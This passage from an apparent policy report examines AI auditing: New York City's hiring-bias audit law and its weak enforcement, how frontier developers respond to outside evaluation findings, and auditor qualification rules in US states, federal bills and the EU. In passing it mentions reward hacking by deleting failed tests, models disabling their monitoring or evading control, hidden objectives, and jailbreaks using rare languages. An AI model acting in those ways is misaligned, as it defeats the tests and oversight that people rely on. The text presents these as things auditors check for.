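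The law does not cover age or disability, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. Under this law, an employer whose software selects women at a fifth of the rate for men can keep using it once it has published the figure and notified candidates, though other discrimination laws still apply. The city expected publicity to reduce bias because applicants could avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would choose fairer tools to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

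### Who decides whether the law applies

In practice, the employer decides whether the law covers a tool. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Suppose one employer gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight, and experience and the interview 30 percent each. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. A second employer uses the same software but gives the score and experience 40 percent each and the interview 20 percent. It doesn't need an audit, because experience counts as much as the score. An applicant can't tell these employers apart, and the law offers no formal way to challenge either one's decision.

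Earlier drafts were broader and would have put the duty on the companies that make the software. One person Groves interviewed blamed "quite heavy lobby from the larger employment companies" for narrowing the scope.

### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

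*Null Compliance* reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It also drew on a list that included employers already known to have published audits, which may have raised the count.

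Other searches found similarly few audits. Groves, working for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found only around 20 employers in the city that had published one. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. More than 98 percent of the Fortune 500 use software to manage job applications, although the law would not cover all of it.

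An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no visible audit is breaking the law or is exempt from it, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The employer might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might have hidden the report in an obscure corner of its website. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

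The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers don't know why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

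Selective publication could easily produce this pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the tools do badly. If 20 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, and only one of the 50 with bad results does, the public will see 21 audits, 20 of them good. Readers would think about 5 percent of tools have a problem, when the true figure is 50 percent.

An employer's lawyer may have good reason to advise against publishing a low ratio on the company's website, because anyone who wants to sue could use it as evidence. If publishing carries a 10 percent chance of a lawsuit that costs $1 million, its expected cost is $100,000. The largest fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. With a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the expected fine for a year of not publishing is about $27,000. Publishing would be cheaper only if the city caught more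 than 18 percent of such employers.

### How the city enforced it

The city was unlikely to catch that many. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, also handles matters such as sick leave and deceptive sales. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, its commissioner at the time, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. She added that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

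The lack of complaints was weak evidence that employers were complying. A rejected applicant rarely knows whether software influenced the decision, let alone how much. Even people who tried to complain often failed. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, and staff made test calls to the city's helpline as part of the review. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

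The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers had published the results. The department had mostly not used its own investigation procedures or the city's technology experts. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review could have caught employers that had published nothing.

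*Null Compliance* describes the department as dependent on complaints, with no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's review found that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. In its reply, the department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, though the way it had looked for them made this less reassuring.

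Enforcement may now get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a research division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine wants to emphasise enforcing existing city laws. It is too early to know whether this will produce more audits or better ones.

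### A failure of the law or of auditing?

After 15 interviews with 17 practitioners and experts, Groves concluded that Local Law 144 had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. This is a fair verdict on the law but weaker evidence against audits in general, because the law's failure is little guide to whether audits work if most of them were never done.

Most of what went wrong was avoidable. The city let employers decide whether they were covered, attached no consequence to a bad result and gave enforcement to a department without the relevant expertise. It also kept no central register of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for reports. They found that some employers and auditors had replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address, which erased the old results. A law could fix all of this without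 changing how auditors work.

Other problems would remain under a better law. Auditors told Groves that getting data was their biggest obstacle. The employer has to commission the audit, but the vendor usually holds the data and the model, and the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. Many applicants would still decline to state their race or sex.

The law may have had some effects that a count of published audits would miss. It gave auditors a standard test, and some auditors said it had led companies to adopt wider responsible-AI practices. These reports deserve some caution because they are second-hand and come from people who mostly sell audits. In a clearer example, one employer told the Cornell researchers that, because of the law, it did not use automated tools for New York jobs, though it used them elsewhere. This does not necessarily benefit applicants, since nobody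 has to audit the recruiters who read their applications instead.

None of these studies compared hiring before and after the law, so nobody knows whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it or made no difference.

### How AI developers respond to outside findings

Frontier developers have faced a different kind of scrutiny, mostly from evaluators who publish problems that no law obliges the developer to fix. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, is an attempt to find out what happens next. Stephen Casper, who also led the study arguing that auditors need more than black-box access, wrote it with three colleagues. They narrowed down the published findings in stages:

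1. They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. They kept the 211 that reported a bad test result for an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own published safety frameworks.
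3. They identified 179 of these that met criteria for significant risk, which they had set in advance.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent.

A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company said publicly that it was responding to the finding. Suppose an evaluator shows that a chatbot will help with a dangerous experiment if the user writes in a rare language. A notice from the developer crediting the evaluator and describing a new filter for that language would count. A general statement about improving safety would not, and neither would a filter that the developer added without telling anyone.

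The 86 percent may include findings that companies acted on without saying so publicly. A developer may fix a flaw quietly because an announcement would help attackers or embarrass the company. It may already have been working on the problem and see no reason to credit an outsider, or it may have told the evaluator privately what it did. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the most recent findings before the study came out.

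Based on the published counts alone, companies could have acted on anywhere from 14 percent of the 179, if they quietly fixed none of the 154, to 100 percent, if they fixed them all. If they fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57 percent. Even the 14 percent figure assumes that the announced measures were real, and those measures might still not work. For models that are still available, repeating the original tests could reveal more than searching for announcements.

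Developers' silence about repairs is a problem even if they have fixed the flaws. A hospital choosing a chatbot can read that an evaluator found a dangerous fault last year, but often can't find out whether the fault is still there. Other developers can't learn from the repair, and the evaluator doesn't know whether to keep working on the problem or move on.

Governments have done little to fill the gap. The Belfer Center researchers found documented effects on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of these involved binding action.

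### Cases where somebody acted

The same study implies that companies publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to 25 significant findings, though they had no general duty to do so. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of its own AI systems after METR reviewed it in 2026, as both organisations reported that October. HireVue began acting on ORCAA's findings before ORCAA published its report.

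In both examples the company had given the outside evaluator access, so it presumably thought the findings might be useful. The evaluator could also talk to someone able to change the system. An academic who finds a flaw through the public website may have neither advantage. Companies may therefore respond more often to reviews they invite, so a few successful collaborations are weak evidence of how a company will treat an unwelcome finding from a stranger.

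The review of Local Law 144 was itself an audit of a city department, which gave an unusually clear response. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised to clarify how people can complain, train its staff, consult the city's technology experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It would not study why complaints were so rare or set up a process to look for violations that nobody had complained about. According to Timko and Schmidt, it also declined to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

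These refusals matter because a complaint-based system tends to miss employers that publish nothing. But the refusals are on record, so a city councillor can ask the department to justify them, which no one can do with a finding that a company has never acknowledged.

### Making a response more likely

A duty to reply to audit findings would make it much easier to see what companies do about them. For each serious finding, a developer could have, say, 60 days to state whether it accepts the result, what it will change and by when. If the details would help attackers, the developer could send the full reply to a regulator and publish a summary. Researchers could then count refusals and broken promises instead of guessing why a company has said nothing.

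A developer can easily satisfy a duty to reply with empty words, so the reply has to be specific enough to check. An evaluator learns almost nothing from "We have strengthened our safeguards", but would learn far more if the developer said that it changed a particular filter on 3 March and that 4 of the evaluator's 200 test prompts now succeed, down from 90.

Someone has to check whether an audit led to changes. The New York City Comptroller's *Annual Audit Report FY2023* describes follow-up audits that found several city agencies had improved after earlier criticism. One of them, the department that enforces Local Law 144, had strengthened its enforcement of the sick-leave law. The Comptroller's office was reporting on its own success, but the example suggests that the department can respond when an auditor keeps checking.

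In 2026, state auditors found that New York City had only partly carried out their 2023 recommendations on its own use of AI. City & State (2026) reports that the city was relying on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. Follow-up doesn't guarantee action, but without this review the public would have had only the city's account of its progress.

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. They based this conclusion on other industries, since nobody has yet tested such a system on frontier developers. The conclusion fits the result in Gujarat, where most of the fall in pollution came from the plants the regulator was most likely to punish.

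Laws can change a company's incentives without penalties. At present, an employer that tests for bias and finds it may be creating evidence against itself. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notices instead of audits, but lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). This gives employers a reason to test, although courts would need to distinguish employers that fixed the problems they found from those that only kept the report in case of a lawsuit.

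Even if New York enforced its law perfectly and every covered employer published an audit, those with terrible ratios could carry on as before. The city could instead require any employer with a ratio below some threshold to explain it, correct the tool or justify its use, and have the auditor test the tool again.

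## Who should be qualified to audit AI

If New York City required employers to correct and retest a biased tool, the quality of the retest would depend on the auditor. The city's Local Law 144 requires auditors to be independent but not to have any particular training or experience. Several American states have begun writing rules about who may audit AI. In December, six AI companies promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year.

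### The skills an audit team needs

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues that the experts on an audit team should match those on the development team role for role. A role missing from the audit team "can't be audited", Chiodo told Krywko. At a frontier developer, the audit team could need people who have gathered training data, run pretraining, designed the scoring for reinforcement learning and protected a model's weights. Someone who has designed a scoring system will think to ask whether a model could get a high score by deleting the tests its code failed, while an auditor without that experience might accept the score.

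The rule that an audit team should mirror the development team works well as a checklist of subjects, but requiring the same number of people is too demanding, because one person can cover several roles and a specialist can join for a week. The rule also leaves out any expertise the developers lack. If nobody who built a hiring tool understands employment law, an audit team chosen this way won't understand it either.

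Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, divides the skills between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. Desai thinks that an audit needs both and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

Schellman sells assurance, so Desai has an interest in keeping assurance professionals involved, but the audit of the imaginary bank supports Desai's point. An engineer could have written the 2,000 pairs of loan applications without asking a contractor where the case notes came from. An accountant might have traced the notes to the broker but not thought to compare the reference code with a made-up one.

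Both might still miss something that a debt adviser would know. For example, people who change their surname when they marry may have a credit history split between two names. More women than men do this, so an assistant that penalises short credit histories could disadvantage women even if it ignored first names. Swapping names on otherwise identical applications would not reveal this.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists more diverse perspectives and expertise among the possible benefits of outside assessment. It also warns that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. People who work in the setting can often predict this better than an engineer. For example, a recruiter may know that colleagues read only the top ten names on a busy day, regardless of their instructions.

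These people can help most at the start, when the team chooses what to test, and at the end, when it decides whether a result matters. They don't have to learn to read a model's activations. The auditor should pay them and record their advice. Otherwise a company could invite a community group to one meeting and then advertise the group's involvement.

### Ways to establish competence

A client who could easily judge an auditor's skill would have less need of an auditor, so clients and regulators look for outside signs of competence. The table compares the main ones.

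| Method | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for an individual | What one person knows | Whether the firm gives that person enough time and freedom |
| Accreditation of a firm | The firm's procedures, staff and impartiality | Any work outside the standard it covers |
| State registration | Who the auditor is and how it describes its methods | Whether the methods work |
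| State licensing | Whether the auditor meets the state's conditions for entry | Poor work after the licence arrives |
| Government testing institute | The AI models themselves | Most ordinary products, such as hiring tools |
| Inspection of auditors | A sample of finished audits | Faults that the inspectors don't recognise either |

Certificates for individuals are the quickest to set up. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit information systems, already offers one in AI auditing to holders of certain other audit qualifications. The British government's 2025 roadmap for the assurance industry treated professional certification as the most promising first step. But an exam can test much more easily whether candidates know what a backdoor is than whether they could find one. Even a well-qualified auditor may do poor work if a manager allows only three days for the job.

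Accreditation covers the whole firm. An authority such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service examines a firm's records and watches its auditors at work. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. The standard provides a real check, but only on the certification of management systems, so a firm could meet it without ever having searched a model for a hidden objective.

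People often confuse registration with licensing. A register is an official list that an auditor can usually join by filling in a form and paying a fee. To license auditors, a state has to approve each one first, so it can exclude unskilled auditors if its officials know which skills to look for.

A government can avoid the problem of approving private auditors by setting up an institute that tests models with its own staff, as the UK AI Security Institute does for frontier models. Such an institute can employ people with security clearance and does not need the developer's fee. However, it is unlikely to have enough staff to examine every company's hiring software, and its experts in cyberattacks may know little about how a bank supervises its loan officers.

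Only inspection checks the quality of finished audits. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors review selected audits to check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked similarly.

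AI auditing has no equivalent of this board. Such a board would need inspectors at least as skilled as the auditors, so it would have to compete with auditing firms for the same few people. It would also need some agreement on what a good audit looks like.

### Illinois requires competence but does not test it

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire a third party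 every year to audit its compliance with these and related duties.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Levi and colleagues summarise this as a requirement for technical expertise, but the wording is looser. Read literally, the clause requires the auditor to have hired such experts before, but does not specify how many, how recently, or whether any of them must work on the audit.

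Nobody has to approve the auditor in advance, so the developer makes the first judgement about who is competent. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to have the required audit, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer hired a weak auditor, a court might have to decide whether the result counted as an audit.

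The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where those standards are written down. An auditor of frontier AI can use some of them, such as the rules on documenting evidence, but they don't cover how many test conversations are enough.

The reporting rules may improve audit quality more than the competence clause. The auditor's report must name the people involved, describe the methods and the information reviewed, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a copy within 30 days of receiving the report, with redactions only where the Act permits them. If the names are not redacted, readers can look up whether anyone on the team has tested a frontier model.

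The skills an auditor needs also depend on what the law requires. An auditor can read the minutes to check whether a developer reviewed its plan once a year. But to check whether the developer properly assessed the danger of a model evading control, the auditor must understand how that danger is tested. Because the developer writes the plan, even a skilled auditor may have to report full compliance with a weak plan.

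### California's registry and verification organisations

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

A covered audit is defined narrowly as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows the safety plan that California already makes it publish would probably count. An academic who tests a public chatbot for bias out of curiosity would not have to register. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the law as a ban on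 any AI audit by an unregistered person or company, which is broader than the text.

To register, an auditor must list any certifications it holds, describe its services in no more than 500 words and submit a standard procedure. The procedure must name the standards it applies and explain any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law requires the people on each audit to "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, which fits the idea that competence belongs to a team. But it requires no exam or trial audit. The auditor decides whether its own team is competent, and the state is likely to learn of a mistake only if someone complains. The registry must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

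The rules on conflicts of interest are more specific. A firm may not audit a system that it materially helped to design or run. It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the matter under audit. The enacted law bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client only while the audit is under way. An earlier version would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.

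The law treats licensed accountants differently, deeming them to have met its requirements on competence and independence if they follow their profession's own standards. Those standards require competence, so a tax specialist could not properly take on an AI audit just because they hold a licence. However, if the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which would then have to judge work on AI even though it does not license people to do that work.

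The second law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for this title. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation that take into account failings such as misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses.

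No company has to hire one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer might still want an audit by such an organisation to show to customers or a court. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

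An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have used a model's certificate as a defence against claims for injury or damage. A later draft reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Either version would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. By June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill instead proposed a seven-member commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law contains neither the legal protection nor the commission.

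Virginia's legislature passed HB 797, which directs a joint commission on technology to study how the state could license outside AI auditors and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes to plan.

### The White House accord

Six companies may have auditors before any of these laws takes full effect. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess their safeguards. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Each is also to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January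 2027.

The pledges are voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Desai points out that the accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire experienced model testers and give them access to its staff, another could hire a consultancy to review some documents, and both would have kept their pledges.

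The choice of auditor is harder because each company must hire one a month before it must have minimum standards, which the auditor may be checking. If those standards depend on, say, tests of whether a model tries to disable its monitoring, a firm that specialises in document reviews will be the wrong choice. The companies could reduce this risk by signing a short first contract or letting the auditor bring in specialists later. They could also publish each auditor's name, qualifications and scope of work, so that outsiders could see how differently the six companies had interpreted the same promise.

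### Federal bills

Congress has introduced many AI bills but made limited progress towards enacting them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The most detailed on auditors is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, its sponsors say they revised the auditing provisions of an earlier draft after seven weeks of feedback. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in a House committee. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

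The bill has two tiers. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, under a competence clause almost identical to the one in Illinois. Developers that spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time.

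To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit its methods and the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. An under secretary at the Department of Commerce, who could consult expert panels, would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that its whole plan was adequate to ensure acceptable levels of risk. This is by far the strictest entry rule among the American measures. It may be too strict to apply honestly, because no existing method reliably finds a hidden objective, and an official who took "ensure" seriously might not be able to license anybody.

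The government would also have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified failed to keep risk at an acceptable level. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This would give auditors a strong reason to report weaknesses, but it might also encourage them to list every conceivable one, leaving the developer to work out which were serious.

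The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the bill would create a market of verifiers and attract top people, including former engineers from the big AI companies and veterans of insurance. Guaranteed demand probably would attract people, but requiring independence from the industry could exclude some of those engineers, especially any who still own shares in their former employer. The regulations would have to specify how long ago a verifier must have left an AI company and which holdings they must have sold.

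### Outside assessors in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the makers of most systems classed as high-risk, including hiring tools, assess those systems themselves. Outside assessment applies mainly to certain biometric systems and to AI in products, such as many medical devices, that already need it under other laws. The outside assessors, called "notified bodies", are organisations that a national authority has examined and designated. They must be independent of the companies they assess and have staff with suitable technical knowledge, and the authority can withdraw their designation.

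The most powerful general-purpose models come under separate rules. Under a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the Act, developers should have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. Unlike the White House accord, the code defines "qualified" as having expertise in the risk in question, experience of testing models, and adequate information security. The European Commission's AI Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

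The code makes two main exceptions. A developer may skip the outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The second exception is sensible when evaluators are scarce, but a developer could abuse it by offering too little money or by asking for a combination of skills that hardly anyone has. To catch this, the AI Office would have to read the advertisement as well as the developer's account of the search.

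### Standards first or audits first

Companies and trade groups have often resisted mandatory audits, and several technology trade associations opposed the June version of SB 813. One argument for waiting is that nobody can say who is qualified to apply standards that don't yet exist. A state that registers auditors too early may give an official number to people whose methods don't work. It may also lock in today's methods, because firms that have invested in them will resist better ones.

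There is evidence for this objection. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which is not an industry group, describes effective assessment as an open technical and policy problem and says it remains very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want them to. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

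Supporters reply that standards come from practice. In 2024 Anthropic thought the standards were not yet worked out, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it as saying that the way to learn was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". New York's hiring law, despite its failures, gave auditors a common test to run and argue about.

Financial auditing also developed in this order. American law began requiring independent audits of many companies' accounts in 1933, but the profession did not adopt a general set of auditing standards until the late 1940s. Between those dates, a scandal broke at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company that had invented about $19 million of its assets, including stock in warehouses that did not exist. The auditors had not inspected the stock because normal practice did not require it. Afterwards, the profession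 made inspecting stock a standard part of an audit.

The history supports the reply, but investors relied on those early audits and lost money. An AI developer's first audits might also wrongly reassure people, about harms that are much harder to reverse than a loss on shares.

Lawmakers could limit the danger by giving early audits less weight. California has partly done this, since an audit under SB 813 doesn't prove in court that a developer was careful. The law also requires the agency to convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, before auditors can rely on its criteria. But those criteria are due on 1 January 2028, the day Illinois starts requiring audits, so the first auditors in Illinois will have little chance to learn from them.

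### Strict entry and the shortage of auditors

A regulator that wants only good auditors may end up with too few. A hypothetical practical exam illustrates the trade-off. The regulator gives each applicant ten models, some with a planted fault, and asks which are faulty. Researchers have used similar games to compare auditing methods.

Suppose 100 firms apply. Forty are skilled and classify each model correctly 90 percent of the time. The other 60 guess and are right half the time. Forty companies need an audit, each firm can do one a year, and the companies pick at random from the firms that passed. The table shows roughly what happens at different pass marks.

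| Correct answers needed | Audits by skilled firms | Audits by guessers | Companies without an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exam | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 of 10 | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 of 10 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 of 10 | 29 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 of 10 | 14 | 0 | 26 |

A moderate exam is much better than none. Raising the pass mark from 8 to 9 prevents two bad audits but loses eight good ones, because about a quarter of the skilled firms fail through bad luck. A regulator should accept the higher mark only if a bad audit does far more harm than a missing one because of the false reassurance it gives.

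No regulator has such a clear-cut exam. An auditor who is good at finding planted faults may be worse at finding natural ones, and the exam would not test interviewing, knowledge of the law or the courage to report bad news. It would still show more about an auditor's skill than a 500-word description does.

Audits of frontier models are few, but each needs many specialists. If the six companies in the accord each needed 15 people for three months a year, they would need about 23 full-time staff in total. METR alone has about 35 employees, though they also do research. Conflict-of-interest rules could turn this seemingly manageable supply into a shortage by excluding everyone who recently worked for the client or owns shares in it. Governments could ease the shortage by lending staff from their testing institutes. Strict entry requirements are still easier to justify for these audits because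 a mistake could do so much harm.

The basic statistics for auditing hiring tools are easier to learn, but there are far more systems to check, and an expensive licence could drive out small auditors. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate, based on an earlier version of the bill, that the auditor registry would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 1,000 auditors shared the whole cost equally, each would pay $5,000 to $10,000 a year. If only 100 registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000, which a two-person consultancy could not afford, though a large accounting firm easily could.

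Desai also warns that if assurance becomes too expensive for smaller developers, much of the market will go without it. For lower-risk systems, a cheap registry with frequent inspection of finished audits would probably work better than a high barrier to entry. New audit firms could enter and learn, and inspectors could remove those that did poor work.

The FRONTIER Act contains two practical ideas for managing a shortage of auditors. A licensed organisation could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for all of it, so no single firm would need every skill that Chiodo lists. The largest developers would also not have to hire a licensed organisation until a year after the government had licensed the first one with room for a client. This delay would keep the law from requiring audits that nobody could legally perform. But the requirement would never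 take effect if the government never licensed such an organisation, so the bill would also need a deadline for the government to act.
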